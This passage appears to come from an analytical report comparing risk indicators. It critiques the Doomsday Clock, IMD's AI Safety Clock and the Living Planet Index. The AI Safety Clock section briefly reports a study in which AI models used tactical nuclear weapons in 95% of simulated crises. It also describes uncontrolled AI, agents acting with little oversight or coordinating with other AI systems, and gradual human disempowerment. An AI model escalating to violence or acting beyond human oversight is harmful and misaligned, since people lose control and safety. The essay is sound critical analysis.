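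Part of the difficulty comes from Langsdorf's drawing, which used only the last quarter-hour of a twelve-hour clock. TaoSecurity's *The Doomsday Clock* (2007), a post on a computer security blog, asked whether the Bulletin would switch to seconds and then nanoseconds if greater threats appeared. The Bulletin switched to seconds in 2020. The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) attributes the switch to rapid global changes, but the board also had little room left on the clock. At two minutes to midnight, it could have moved the hands forward by a whole minute only once without reaching midnight.

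The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that a clock implies a timetable when there isn't one. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year. The chance of getting through n years without a war is then

S = 0.99ⁿ

If the chance of war is 1% every year, the chance of getting through the 79 years from 1947 to 2026 without one is 45%. The chance of war in the 80th year is still 1%, because the risk does not grow as the years pass. The hands of a clock that represented this risk would never move, but most people expect a clock to count down. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *How To Read the Doomsday Clock* (2022), SJ Beard, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, believed for many years that the hands showed how much time was left. If a future specialist read the clock that way, many other people probably do too.

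The Bulletin itself has published a complaint about the missing rule. In *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight*, Vaidyanathan (2022) describes coaching a team of Stanford students for an ethics competition. They each spent several hours in the Bulletin's archives and could not work out how events translated into seconds, such as how many the Trump administration had added or the Biden administration had taken away. The team's captain, Sarah Yribarren, concluded that the board had thought carefully about the general "vibe" and then put a number on it. She wanted a codebook that showed the effect of each development. Bronson had answered Pinker by pointing to a "painstaking and serious process", but outsiders can't see that process, so they can't check its result.

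Vaidyanathan was a research assistant to one of the board's members, so he had more reason than most to defend the clock. He accepts that nuclear risk is very hard to model but thinks seconds could, and perhaps should, correspond to probabilities. Gizmodo (2022) reports that Lawrence Krauss, who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, said the experts converge on a number after a great deal of discussion and that the number is "frankly arbitrary".

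The yearly comparison also lets errors add up over time. If each board mainly asks whether things have got better or worse since the last setting, it adjusts that setting and inherits its errors. With independent errors of about five seconds a year, the typical error after 25 years would be 5 × √25 = 25 seconds. Keeling's group could check a new instrument against old cylinders of gas, but the board has no equivalent reference for comparing today's danger with that of 1984.

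### The crisis that did not move the hands

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight before the crisis and did not move during it, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 04*. Its next move, within a year of the crisis, was back to 12 minutes, according to The Spectator's *What's moved the Doomsday Clock the most?* (2023).

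Wellerstein told Kelvey that one man was setting the Clock and that the Cuban Missile Crisis ended before he had a chance to change it. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020), which is otherwise critical, also accepts that the crisis was too quick. It adds that the Bulletin could not have known about Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who argued against starting a war. Moving the Clock back in 1963 is also defensible, since the crisis had made the American and Soviet governments more cautious and they had just signed a treaty.

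These are good excuses for Rabinowitch, but they limit what anyone can learn from the Clock's history. A reader who took the settings as a record of danger would conclude that October 1962 was no more dangerous than 1947, when only one country had the bomb. Some people misremember the settings. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (2026), which calls for the Bulletin to retire the Clock, says it came closest to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis, as a measure of danger should have.

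The board can now move the hands at any time but usually waits for January. It did not move them when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Bronson explained that the previous decision had already taken the rising tension into account. In January 2023, it moved them ten seconds closer to midnight, mainly because of the war. Both decisions may have been reasonable, since the war could have turned out more dangerous than the board expected, but outsiders can't tell whether the board counted part of the same danger twice.

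The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* notes that the Clock stood at three minutes to midnight both in the mid-1980s, when the world had roughly 60,000 nuclear weapons, and in 2015. The Conversation's *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight* asks why the Clock should be closer to midnight than it was during the Cuban crisis.

In Kelvey's article, Beard answers that the Clock measures how well leaders are responding to global risks. The world may be no more dangerous than in the Cold War, but it has more existential risks to deal with, so it needs more cooperation and is further from having enough. This reading is coherent and explains the late settings better than a simple measure of danger would. But the Bulletin has not kept to it. In 2020 it described the new setting as a warning that international security was more dangerous than it had ever been, "even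 at the height of the Cold War".

### Wars, warming and party politics

Climate change, which was added to the Clock later, behaves differently over time from nuclear risk. Wellerstein pointed this out in 2012, after a year in which little had changed. The danger of nuclear war may stay the same if countries do nothing new about their weapons, but climate change gets worse if they do nothing new about emissions, because carbon dioxide keeps accumulating. An uneventful year should therefore move a climate clock forward but not a nuclear one.

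"Midnight" could also mean different things for the two risks, since a nuclear war might last hours, whereas warming does its damage over decades. Lawyers, Guns & Money objects that nobody can combine such things into one measure, and a reader who commented on Vaidyanathan's article wanted the board to drop climate change because it made the nuclear message harder to understand. If nuclear risk fell and climate risk rose in the same year, the hands might not move, and the public would not learn of either change.

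In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, a representative of the Bulletin defends the Clock's simplicity. The board asks experts to put nuance aside and say whether things are getting better or worse, which they find very uncomfortable. Most people will never read separate assessments of missile defence and synthetic biology, so a single answer may be the only one that reaches them. The Bulletin does explain each risk separately, but it doesn't give each one its own clock setting.

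Conservative critics have accused the board of following party politics. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Doomsday Clock' Will Remain Unchanged Under Biden* notes that the hands last went back in 2010, under Barack Obama, and that newspapers blamed Donald Trump for the 2017 move. Bronson's account gives this some support. She told The Walrus that the board moved the hands forward in 2017, instead of back, after Trump's election and his withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and the nuclear deal with Iran. But he announced both withdrawals after the January 2017 setting, so the board must have been reacting to what he had said and what it expected him to do.

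The clock's longer record fits the accusation of partisanship less well. The hands moved away from midnight after Ronald Reagan, a Republican, signed a missile treaty in 1987. They were furthest from midnight under another Republican, George H. W. Bush, and moved closer in 2023 under Joe Biden, a Democrat. The board rewards arms control, which one American party has favoured more than the other in recent decades.

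The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever* objects more generally that climate scientists have no special expertise in statecraft or economics. The 2026 statement does go well beyond science, for example by asking Congress to repudiate Trump's "war on renewable energy". Scientists can be right about policy, but their authority on physics doesn't extend to it. Joseph Cirincione, a veteran of nuclear policy, made the opposite complaint in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight* (2026). He predicted that the board would avoid discussing Trump's mental stability, which he considered the greatest nuclear risk, because experts want to seem non-partisan.

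### Can people get used to 85 seconds?

The change to seconds gave the board more room to move the hands but did not keep the announcements alarming. Cirincione says that so close to midnight "you're afraid the metric loses its power", and the reporter who interviewed him had covered the announcements for a decade and felt numb. Wellerstein had warned earlier that moving the hands a little every year without a strong reason would be crying wolf, and he compared the minutes to something the board can use up.

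This is a serious weakness in an indicator whose only purpose is to attract attention. The Keeling curve's annual records bore people too, but scientists still use the measurements, whereas a clock setting that nobody notices has no other use. The board can restore some of the clock's effect only by moving the hands back, which it may be reluctant to do while it believes the danger is growing.

Daniel Zimmer, who studies existential risk at Stanford, thinks the board should set the hands according to the danger, and that if people have grown numb, "that's on us". This is fair if the Clock is a measurement, but its defenders usually answer critics who question its accuracy by calling it a means of persuasion, and by that standard the audience's numbness counts against it. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's current head, replied "We go until midnight" when 404 Media asked how close the hands could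 get before the metaphor broke down.

### Fame without proof of influence

The Clock is famous. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2022 Doomsday Clock mentions* (2022) lists coverage by CNN, the BBC, *USA Today* and others, although the hands did not move that year. Bell says traffic to the Bulletin's website is rising and that a plain statement by scientists would not have the same global reach. She is probably right about the reach, but she runs the Bulletin, and more visits to its website don't show that anyone changed their mind.

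The Clock meets Wellerstein's modest standard, which is that journalists write about it and the issues behind it when the setting changes. He says it has never produced public outcry or radical change, and that no organisation, however prestigious, could fix such problems by announcing that the world is in a bad place. Cirincione says the Clock "works" and has a proven track record, but his evidence is that rival symbols have attracted less attention.

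There is no clear evidence that the Clock influenced arms control either. Kelvey considers it impossible to say whether the Clock helped bring about the 1991 treaty that cut nuclear arsenals. The Bulletin's own history credits the 1987 missile treaty to the two leaders and public opposition in Western Europe. The Bulletin moved the Clock's hands after that treaty, so the treaty was a cause of the new setting.

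A correlation between the Clock's settings and some later outcome, such as a measure of public health, would be weak evidence that the Clock affected that outcome. The hands have moved only 27 times since 1947, and health has changed over the same decades because of medicine, wealth and much else. Wars and economic crises can also harm health while giving the board a reason to move the hands, which would produce a correlation even if nobody had ever heard of the Clock.

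Vaidyanathan urged the Bulletin to study the Clock's effect on the public systematically, which would be fairly easy. The announcement comes on a known date, so pollsters could question one random sample the week before and another the week after. To test Bell's claim that people respond to the symbol, researchers could show some people the setting and others only the written statement.

### When frightening messages backfire

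Such research would also need to look for harm. Vaidyanathan cites a nuclear policy expert who has had to write to people who were having suicidal thoughts because they believed nuclear war was imminent. The New Statesman complained that an image of 90 seconds to midnight is not empowering, because it suggests there is no time left to prevent anything.

Two experiments on climate messages suggest that fear can also make some people stop believing a warning. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer started from the idea that many people need to believe the world is just. A message that innocent people, including children, will suffer terribly contradicts that belief, and people can protect the belief by doubting the message.

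In the first experiment, 97 students in California read one of two versions of an article about global warming. Both began with the same facts, but one ended with devastating consequences and the other with possible solutions. The hopeful version generally made readers less sceptical about global warming, while the dire version made those who believed strongly in a just world more sceptical.

The second experiment had only 45 participants. Feinberg and Willer had them unscramble sentences suggesting either that the world is just or that it is not, then showed them alarming videos about global warming. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical about warming and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

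These samples are very small. For two groups of n people each, the 95% margin of error on a standardised difference is about

1.96 × √(2/n)

With 22 or 23 people in a group, that is nearly 0.6. The frozen lake had an effect of 0.4 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, so a study of this size could easily have missed it. Small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because only a large difference can be distinguished from chance variation.

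A much larger experiment later tested frightening messages and ten other approaches, though it was not a replication. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), recruited 59,440 people in 63 countries. Provoking negative emotions with these messages increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by about 12%. Making climate change feel closer to home did the most to strengthen belief in it. None of the 11 approaches got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced the effort they put in.

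If the Clock works the same way, we would expect it to produce alarming headlines like January's, which people pass on but do little about. The hopeful article in the first experiment also offered solutions, as does the 2026 statement, which suggests talks between the United States and Russia on limiting their arsenals, among other steps. A headline about 85 seconds to midnight leaves these out.

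### IMD's AI Safety Clock

In September 2024 IMD, a Swiss business school, launched the *AI Safety Clock*, which tracks the risk of "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence". IMD uses this term for AI that is highly capable across many kinds of task and acts without human oversight. Midnight is the point at which such a system could do significant harm. That is much less severe than the end of civilisation, which midnight represents on the Doomsday Clock, so the two clocks are not comparable. A reader who compared them would see AI at 18 minutes to midnight and the world at 85 seconds, and might wrongly conclude that AI was nothing to worry about.

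IMD assesses AI on three dimensions: sophistication (how well systems reason and solve problems), autonomy (how far they can act without people), and execution (how much they can do in the physical world, including through infrastructure and weapons). The staff also consider laws and companies' safety policies, which could slow the clock or turn it back. They draw on their own research, expert opinion, and a proprietary dashboard that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds.

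IMD's clock started at 29 minutes to midnight and had reached 20 by September 2025. On 16 March 2026, IMD (2026) announced a move to 18 minutes, and the clock was still there in early September. IMD's reasons for the move included four major models released within 25 days, AI agents in products from Microsoft, Google and GitHub, and a Pentagon strategy to become an "AI-first" force. IMD also cited a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated nuclear crises.

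IMD contrasts its approach with predictions that rest only on subjective opinion, and the dashboard does give it a broader base of evidence than one expert's guess. But outsiders can't recompute the setting, because they have neither the dashboard nor the experts' judgments. The way IMD combines the dimensions could matter a great deal. It argues that even a very sophisticated and autonomous system poses limited risk if it can't carry out its plans, which suggests that a low score on one dimension should hold down the total. Take invented scores of 0.9 for sophistication, 0.9 for autonomy and 0.1 for execution. The ordinary average is 0.63, while the geometric mean is

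∛(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.43

If better robots doubled the execution score from 0.1 to 0.2, the average would rise by only 0.03 and the geometric mean by 0.11. Readers can see which increase occurred if a composite index has a published formula. With IMD's clock, they can't tell whether humanoid robots accounted for most of a two-minute move or almost none of it.

News is also a doubtful source for a measure of risk, because more coverage may mean more danger or just more announcements. As evidence for the March move, IMD lists Tesla's target of making up to 10 million robots a year, which was only a plan, and job cuts at the payments company Block, which may well affect people's influence over the economy but don't bring uncontrolled AI any closer.

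The clock's pace is hard to reconcile with the text that accompanies it. The hands moved nine minutes in the first year (0.75 a month) and then two minutes in six months (0.33 a month), which suggests that the approach to danger had slowed by more than half. Yet IMD described the release of new models in those six months as "relentless" and called the spread of AI agents the period's defining shift. Perhaps IMD was already holding minutes in reserve, as Wellerstein advised the Bulletin to do. At the average pace since 2024, the clock would reach midnight in about September 2028, but IMD explicitly warns against such a forecast.

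### What a separate AI clock adds

The main advantage of IMD's clock is its narrower subject. A treaty between nuclear powers can't offset a growing danger from AI, as it could on the Doomsday Clock. IMD's clock also covers the loss of human control, which gets little space in the Doomsday Clock statement. IMD names developments that could move the hands next, including AI agents that operate continuously across organisations with little oversight, and models that plan far ahead or coordinate with other AI systems. This is more than the Bulletin usually offers in advance, although IMD doesn't say how far any of these developments would have to go to move the hands.

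The business school's AI clock also lacks much of what has sustained the Doomsday Clock, which has nearly 80 years of history, Nobel laureates among its sponsors and a place in popular culture, from political cartoons to the comic *Watchmen*. The newer clock depends on the Doomsday Clock for its meaning, and people who are tired of the older clock's warnings may tire of the new ones too.

IMD wants to reach the public, policymakers and business leaders, and says it aims at mainstream media for that reason. The clearest sign of success would be if a regulator cited the clock's setting when proposing a rule, or a company changed its plans because the hands had moved. Either would still need more than the number, since a regulator can't enforce "18 minutes". The underlying reports on agents, weapons and laws would be more useful to them, even without the clock.

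Both clocks also depend on catastrophe arriving at a single moment, midnight. That suits nuclear war or an AI system suddenly escaping control. Gradual disempowerment may have no such moment, so whoever set the hands would have to decide how much influence people can lose before it counts as midnight, and find a way to measure how much they have already lost.

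## The Living Planet Index: many populations averaged into one figure

The Living Planet Index is the average change in the size of thousands of wild animal populations since 1970. The conservation organisation WWF launched it in the late 1990s and publishes it every two years in its *Living Planet Report*. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL) manages the data and calculates the index. The October 2026 edition gives an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022.

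Outsiders can recompute the Living Planet Index, unlike the Doomsday Clock, because ZSL publishes the formula, the code and most of the data. Sceptics can change one rule at a time and see how that affects the result, and several teams have done so. Most of their versions still decline, but by very different amounts.

### From field counts to an index

In this index, a population is a group of animals of one species that researchers have monitored in one place, so the elephants of South Africa and those of Tanzania are separate populations. Some researchers count the animals, and others count nests or breeding pairs. The index covers mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians, but not insects or plants.

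*LPR 2024 Technical Supplement* (Deinet, Marconi and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. ZSL first removes duplicates, such as a British survey of blackbirds that overlaps with a European one. Then it fills the gaps between counts. If a population has at least six counts, ZSL fits a smooth curve to them. If it has fewer, or the curve fits badly, ZSL assumes the population changed by a constant percentage each year between one count and the next.

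The next step is to calculate how much each population changed from one year to the next:

λ = log₁₀(N(y+1) / N(y))

N(y) is the size of the population in year y. If the size stays the same, λ is 0. If it doubles, λ is 0.301, and if it halves, λ is −0.301, so a doubling and a halving cancel out. To limit implausible jumps, ZSL keeps λ between −1 and 1, which correspond to a tenfold decrease and a tenfold increase in one year.

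For each year, ZSL averages λ over all the populations of a species in a region, and then over all the species in a group, such as the birds of sub-Saharan Africa. It combines the averages for the 57 groups into one value each for land, fresh water and sea, giving more weight to groups with more known species, and then averages the three values equally. The result is Λ(y), the overall change for that year.

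Finally, ZSL chains the yearly changes together, starting from 1 in 1970:

I(y+1) = I(y) × 10^Λ(y)

Averaging logarithms this way is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the growth ratios. An index of 0.27 means an average decline of 73%. ZSL also smooths the line slightly and estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the species. The 2024 edition also reported a 73% decline, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 78%. That interval accounts for chance in which species are sampled, but not for uncertainty about the choice of method.

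The index depends heavily on how much weight each group of species gets. On land in Central and South America, amphibians and reptiles together get 48% of the weight, birds 39% and mammals 13%. As an invented example, suppose that in one year amphibian and reptile populations fall by 5%, bird populations fall by 1% and mammal populations stay level. The weighted average decline would be 2.8%, whereas equal weights would give 2.0%.

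ZSL introduced these weights because researchers have monitored far more populations in Europe and North America than in the tropics, where most species live. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) reported that weighting changed the average decline between 1970 and 2012 from 20% to 58%. The reason for the weights is sound, but they give great influence to the regions with the fewest records.

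### Two worked examples

Suppose the index consists of two populations of 100 animals each. One falls to 50 and the other rises to 150, so there are still 200 animals altogether. The growth ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, and their geometric mean is

√(0.5 × 1.5) = 0.87

The index falls by 13%. The growing population would have had to reach 200 to make up for the halving of the other.

Zeros cause a different problem, because the logarithm of zero does not exist. If any count in a series is zero, ZSL adds 1% of the population's average size to every count in that series. Take ten populations of 100 animals, of which nine stay level and one disappears. The last population's counts change from 100 and 0 to 101 and 1, and the geometric mean of the ten ratios is

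(1/101)^(1/10) = 0.63

The index falls by 37%, although only a tenth of the animals are gone. That result depends heavily on the added 1%. Adding 0.1% instead would make the fall 50%, and adding 10% would make it 21%.

Because yearly changes are capped, the same disappearance can lower the index by different amounts depending on how often the population was counted. If the record consists of a count of 100 in one year and zero in the next, λ stops at −1 and the index falls by only 21%. If the two counts are ten years apart, ZSL spreads the drop over ten years, so no single year reaches the cap and the index falls by the full 37%.

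### The 2026 edition

WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species, about 8% of described vertebrate species. According to ZSL's *Living Planet Index*, freshwater populations declined the most, by 85% on average. The steepest regional declines were in Latin America and the Caribbean, at 95%, and in Africa, at 80%. Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026) reports declines of 69% on land and 59% in the sea.

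Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, reports that 50% of the populations are declining, 43% are increasing and 7% are stable. The average can still fall by 73% because the declines are steeper than the increases. An average decline of 73% over 52 years is about 2.5% a year. If half of the populations grew by 2% a year and all counted equally, the other half would have to shrink by 6.8% a year to produce that average. In the real index, many of the steepest declines are also in heavily weighted groups, such as the reptiles and amphibians of Latin America.

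The figure was also 73% in 2024, but wildlife may have kept declining since then. At a decline of 2.5% a year, two more years would move the total only from 73% to 74%, and new data can easily hide a change that small. Ritchie shows that the whole line shifts with each edition, including for past decades, because ZSL adds populations and sometimes changes the rules. The 2024 edition, for example, was the first to exclude species living outside their native range.

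The earlier figures, 60% in 2018 and 69% in 2022, therefore do not form a trend with 73%. Readers who want a trend have to take it from a single edition. The Keeling curve has had corrections too, but opening a new station does not change a carbon dioxide reading from 1970.

Since 2024 WWF has drawn the index on a logarithmic axis. Deinet and colleagues explain that on an ordinary axis the line seems to level off as it gets low, so readers might think the decline has stopped. A 2.5% decline lowers the index by 2.5 points from 100 but by only 0.7 points from 27. METR's chart also uses a logarithmic axis, but to keep early growth visible rather than recent decline.

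### What 73% does not mean

The index measures average change in population size, not how many animals, populations or species the world has lost or what share of them is declining. Headlines regularly get this wrong. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) quotes a *Guardian* headline on the 2018 edition, "Humanity has wiped out 60% of animal populations since 1970", and a similar one from the World Economic Forum. Down To Earth's *Wildlife population plunges close to point of no return* (2024) put "73% lost in 50 years" in its headline, although the article correctly described the figure as an average change.

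Our World in Data uses black rhinos to show how much these quantities can differ. Between 1980 and 2017, Tanzania's population fell from 3,795 to 160, while Botswana's grew from 30 to 50. Together, the two populations lost 95% of their animals. The geometric mean of the two changes is a decline of 74%, and the ordinary average of the percentages is a decline of only 15%. A conservationist could not tell from any of these three figures that one population collapsed while the other made a modest gain.

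Most people wrongly take a 73% decline in wildlife to mean that 73% of it has gone. ZSL, WWF and Our World in Data publish explanations, and some journalists use them. Daily Sabah, for instance, told its readers that the figure was not a headcount. But people who read only the headline don't see these corrections.

The baseline can also be misread. Fixing it at 1970 stops the comparison from drifting but leaves out earlier changes. People had heavily exploited many animal populations long before then, and a population that was already depleted still starts at 100%. Some of today's increases are recoveries from those earlier losses.

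### A few very steep declines

In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (2020), Leung and colleagues asked whether the index reflected a general decline or a small number of collapses. They found that leaving out the most steeply declining populations, less than 3% of the total, turned the average decline into an increase. Robin Freeman, a co-author, helps produce the index at ZSL.

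For example, if 97 populations grow by 10% and three lose 99% of their animals, the geometric mean falls by 4.5%. Without those three, it rises by 10%.

ZSL now tests for this in every edition, but removes the extremes at both ends. This is the fairer test, because removing only the worst results makes any average look better. In 2026, according to Our World in Data, removing the most extreme 2.5% or 5% changed the result by only a few percentage points, and removing the most extreme 10% reduced the decline from 73% to 64%. ZSL also points out that the extreme records are valid data, often from regions and groups with few other records.

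Neither test undermines Leung and colleagues' finding about where the losses are. If a few clusters of populations are collapsing while most are roughly stable, conservationists should concentrate on those clusters, and a single global average doesn't help locate them.

### Random fluctuation and total numbers

Buschke and colleagues (2021) examined how random population fluctuations affect the index. *Accounting for random population fluctuations in the Living Planet Index*, their summary of the study, describes a simulated population that falls from 100 animals to 40, giving a true index of 0.4. When fluctuations were large, the curve that ZSL uses to fill gaps gave inaccurate values for the first and last counts. The error was largest when the decline was strongly curved and smallest when it followed a straight line, so the researchers developed an algorithm that approximates straight-line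 declines in the real data. They concluded that random fluctuations had exaggerated the decline by 9.6%.

The index showed a 68% decline at the time. Even if the correction is 9.6 percentage points, the harsher reading, a decline of about 58% remains. Buschke and colleagues wrote that their results did not invalidate the index.

They also simulated populations that were equally likely to gain or lose a given number of animals, and the index fell even though the average population size stayed the same. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), who are among the index's strongest critics, defend it on this point in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*. They repeated the simulation with 500 populations of 50 animals each. Over time the population sizes diverged, many populations became rare, and any that reached zero could not recover, so a falling index was an appropriate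 description. When the populations were equally likely to grow or shrink by the same factor, the index stayed level.

Puurtinen and colleagues correctly objected in 2022 that the index can fall when the total number of animals does not, as in the example of 50 and 150. This is a good reason not to describe the index as a measure of how much wildlife there is, but it does not show that the geometric mean is a mistake. Populations grow and shrink by multiplication, because the number of births and deaths depends on how many animals there already are. The most numerous species would also dominate a total, so a good year for one species of small fish could outweigh the near-extinction of every rhino species.

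McRae, Cornford and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*, add that a geometric mean responds early. Populations shrink before species die out, so a measure that reacts strongly to shrinking populations can give some warning. But the same sensitivity makes the index react strongly to errors in small counts.

### Short records and sparse early data

Toszogyova and colleagues read ZSL's code line by line and found several features they believe push the index down. One is that the index includes populations with very few counts, sometimes only two. Leaving out the records with only two counts reduced the decline by 14.3%.

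They give the example of a stable population of three animals. One survey counts three and later five, and another counts three and later one. Both second counts are wrong by two, in opposite directions, but the index falls by a quarter:

√(5/3 × 1/3) = 0.75

The effect nearly vanishes in large populations, since miscounting 300 animals by two barely changes the ratio. The example also assumes that the first count was right both times. If first counts are wrong as often as later ones, some records will also go from five to three and others from one to three, and the four ratios multiply to exactly one. Counting errors alone therefore should not produce a decline. They would if researchers tended to start monitoring when numbers were unusually high, and Toszogyova and colleagues note that ecologists usually begin with populations that are already well established.

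In *Maximising time-series inclusion reduces geographic and taxonomic biases*, McRae, Marconi and colleagues, who make the index, accept that records with few counts show larger declines on average. But they argue that the species in those records may really be doing worse, because people monitor wildlife least where it is often most threatened. For example, one study of African birds of prey compared two surveys 20 to 40 years apart and found declines among 42 species. Excluding records with only two counts would remove all of that study's data.

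The other early worry is how few records there are from the 1970s. Because each year's index builds on the year before, an early drop lowers every later value. Toszogyova and colleagues found that between 1974 and 1977, a single declining population of vipers represented all the reptiles and amphibians of Europe, North Africa and northern Asia. Without those four records, the land index for the region changed from a 17% decline to a 72% increase.

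Toszogyova and colleagues acknowledge that ZSL had already excluded the vipers from the published index, but they warn that other groups still depend on one or a few early populations. The index's makers responded by recalculating the global index without the early decades. It fell by 2.54% a year when it started in 1970, and by between 2.54% and 2.78% a year when it started in 1980, 1990 or 2000. This is convincing evidence that sparse data from the 1970s do not cause the global decline, though early gaps could still distort an index for one region or country.

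### What should a zero count as?

The treatment of zeros has a larger effect. Researchers seldom start monitoring a species where it is absent, but they may keep recording zeros after it disappears. Zeros therefore occur more often at the end of a record than at the beginning, and the 1% rule turns them into huge declines. When Toszogyova and colleagues deleted all the zeros, the global decline shrank from 67% to 48%. They argue that extinction and ordinary fluctuation are different processes that researchers should analyse separately.

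Deleting zeros also creates an error. A population that stayed at 100 for a decade and then vanished would count as stable, because only the years before it vanished would remain. McRae and colleagues object that this removes the losses an early-warning indicator is meant to record. They concede that a zero can also mean that surveyors missed the animals or came at the wrong time of year, and that the original source often doesn't explain the zero.

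McRae and colleagues also found that Toszogyova and colleagues had made other changes to ZSL's method, switching off the cap on yearly changes, keeping duplicate records and splitting a record in two wherever a zero occurred in the middle. McRae and colleagues tested these choices on a close copy of the same data.

| Calculation | Average decline, 1970–2016 |
|---|---|
| ZSL's method | 63% |
| Zeros treated as missing, no cap | 39% |
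| Zeros treated as missing, at least five counts, with the cap | 29% |
| Toszogyova and colleagues' method, at least five counts | 16% |
| The same, with the cap and without duplicates | 28% |

The index's makers were right that the missing cap and the duplicates exaggerated the critics' result, but restoring ZSL's rules on those two points raises the decline only from 16% to 28%. Most of the gap between 16% and 63% comes from how each side treats zeros and short records, and neither question has an obviously correct answer.

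McRae and colleagues' best argument against the stricter rules is that they remove data unevenly. On land, the rules would remove 18% of the populations in Europe and northern Asia but 79% of those in Central and South America, leaving only 172 populations to represent the most heavily weighted region. Toszogyova and colleagues consider this less serious than the downward bias, because the weights compensate for missing data. Weights can't supply information about species that are no longer in the sample, but keeping more records doesn't correct a bias that many of them share.

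A newer study, *Assessing the sensitivity and robustness of the Living Planet Index*, tested zeros and gaps separately. Cruz-Rodríguez, Mével and colleagues, including Freeman and three other ZSL researchers, simulated 50,000 populations with a known trend and randomly deleted between 20% and 95% of the data. The index became more erratic but still showed the right direction, and its estimate of a decline's size was clearly wrong only when 95% of the data was missing. A stable trend also remained stable when they deleted counts to match the gaps in the real database.

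When the researchers inserted zeros into stable simulated populations wherever the real database has them, the index declined. Zeros become more common over time in the real database, which helps explain the decline. When they moved the zeros to random positions, the trend became unpredictable.

This shows that zeros alone can make the index fall, but it doesn't show that the real decline is false. If a zero in the database records a population that actually died out, inserting it into a simulated population makes that population die out too, and the index should fall. The study also left out ZSL's weights and treated every population as its own species. When it treated the zeros in the real data as missing, the index still fell. The study recommends finding out what each zero means before deciding how to treat it. That would be slow, because almost 3,000 of the records that McRae and colleagues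 examined contain at least one zero.

### Size and direction

Most of the objections affect only the size of the decline. Correcting for random fluctuation, trimming both extremes, requiring more counts or treating zeros as missing makes it smaller, in some cases by more than half, but the global index still falls. Our World in Data reports that in ZSL's own tests for 2026, leaving out populations with less than ten years of data reduced the decline from 73% to 40%.

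The direction of the trend is less secure when critics make several changes at once or remove only declining populations. Leung and colleagues reversed it by selective removal. *The Living Planet Index is not a reliable measure of population changes*, Toszogyova and colleagues' summary of their work, reports that the corrected index is indistinguishable from no decline when it is not weighted by species numbers. That version mostly describes well-studied animals in Europe and North America, so it is weak evidence about the world, but it does show that much of the global decline comes from tropical regions with few records.

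Toszogyova and colleagues do not conclude that wildlife is doing well. The database could miss some of the worst losses, because researchers often work in protected areas and may not have counted the animals in a forest before it became a plantation. It could also exaggerate losses, because researchers pay special attention to endangered species, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

WWF cites other measures that agree with the index, including measures of species' extinction risk and of how much of a region's original biodiversity remains. These reasonably support the direction of the trend, but they cannot confirm the 73% figure because they measure different things. Anyone who builds a composite index of human influence over AI will face the same difficulty, since different defensible rules can produce very different totals.

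### Headlines and treaties

The index has reached a large audience. According to its makers, the 2020 report drew over 290 million views on social media and 3,560 mentions in the news outlets they monitored within a month. About half of the English-language posts and articles they analysed included the headline figure. David Attenborough and Greta Thunberg have cited the index, and the Netflix series *Our Planet* used the 2018 figure to introduce its subject.

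Those numbers measure attention. They don't show how many people understood the figure or whether anyone changed a belief or a decision, and the headlines suggest that many people did not understand it. WWF also had a large communications staff and striking pictures of animals, so the coverage wasn't due to the index alone.

In 2006 the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on the subject, adopted the Living Planet Index as an indicator of progress. The index later became one of the measures for the Aichi targets, which governments agreed in 2010 and then failed to meet. Under the treaty's current plan, the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework of 2022, it is a supporting indicator for two goals and four targets. Several countries, including Canada and the Netherlands, also have their own versions.

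This is more official use than the Doomsday Clock has ever had, but it is evidence that governments accept the measure, not that they act on it. The framework has also influenced the index, because ZSL excluded non-native animals in 2024 to match the framework's first goal, which refers to the abundance of native wild species. National versions need more caution than the global index because they have fewer records, so each questionable zero or short series has a larger effect.

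### Why "The Science of Hope"?

WWF called its 2024 report *A System in Peril* and its 2026 report *The Science of Hope*, although the headline figure was the same. According to Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026), WWF chose the new title to show that conservation works when people keep it up, and that similar efforts could change the industries that cause most of the damage.

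The report gives four main examples. The number of wild tigers rose from about 3,200 in 2010 to roughly 5,700 in 2025. After 50 years of protection, green sea turtles moved from "endangered" to "least concern" on the international list of threatened species. Atlantic and Pacific bluefin tuna have recovered from overfishing, and some elephant populations in southern Africa are growing where local communities manage the land. The report also discusses "positive tipping points", at which a helpful change becomes cheap enough to spread by itself. According to the report, solar power has reached this point.

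Feinberg and Willer's small experiments offer some support for this approach, since an article about global warming made readers less sceptical if it ended with solutions. The recoveries show that decline can be reversed in particular places, but because they are chosen examples, they provide little evidence of how often conservation succeeds.

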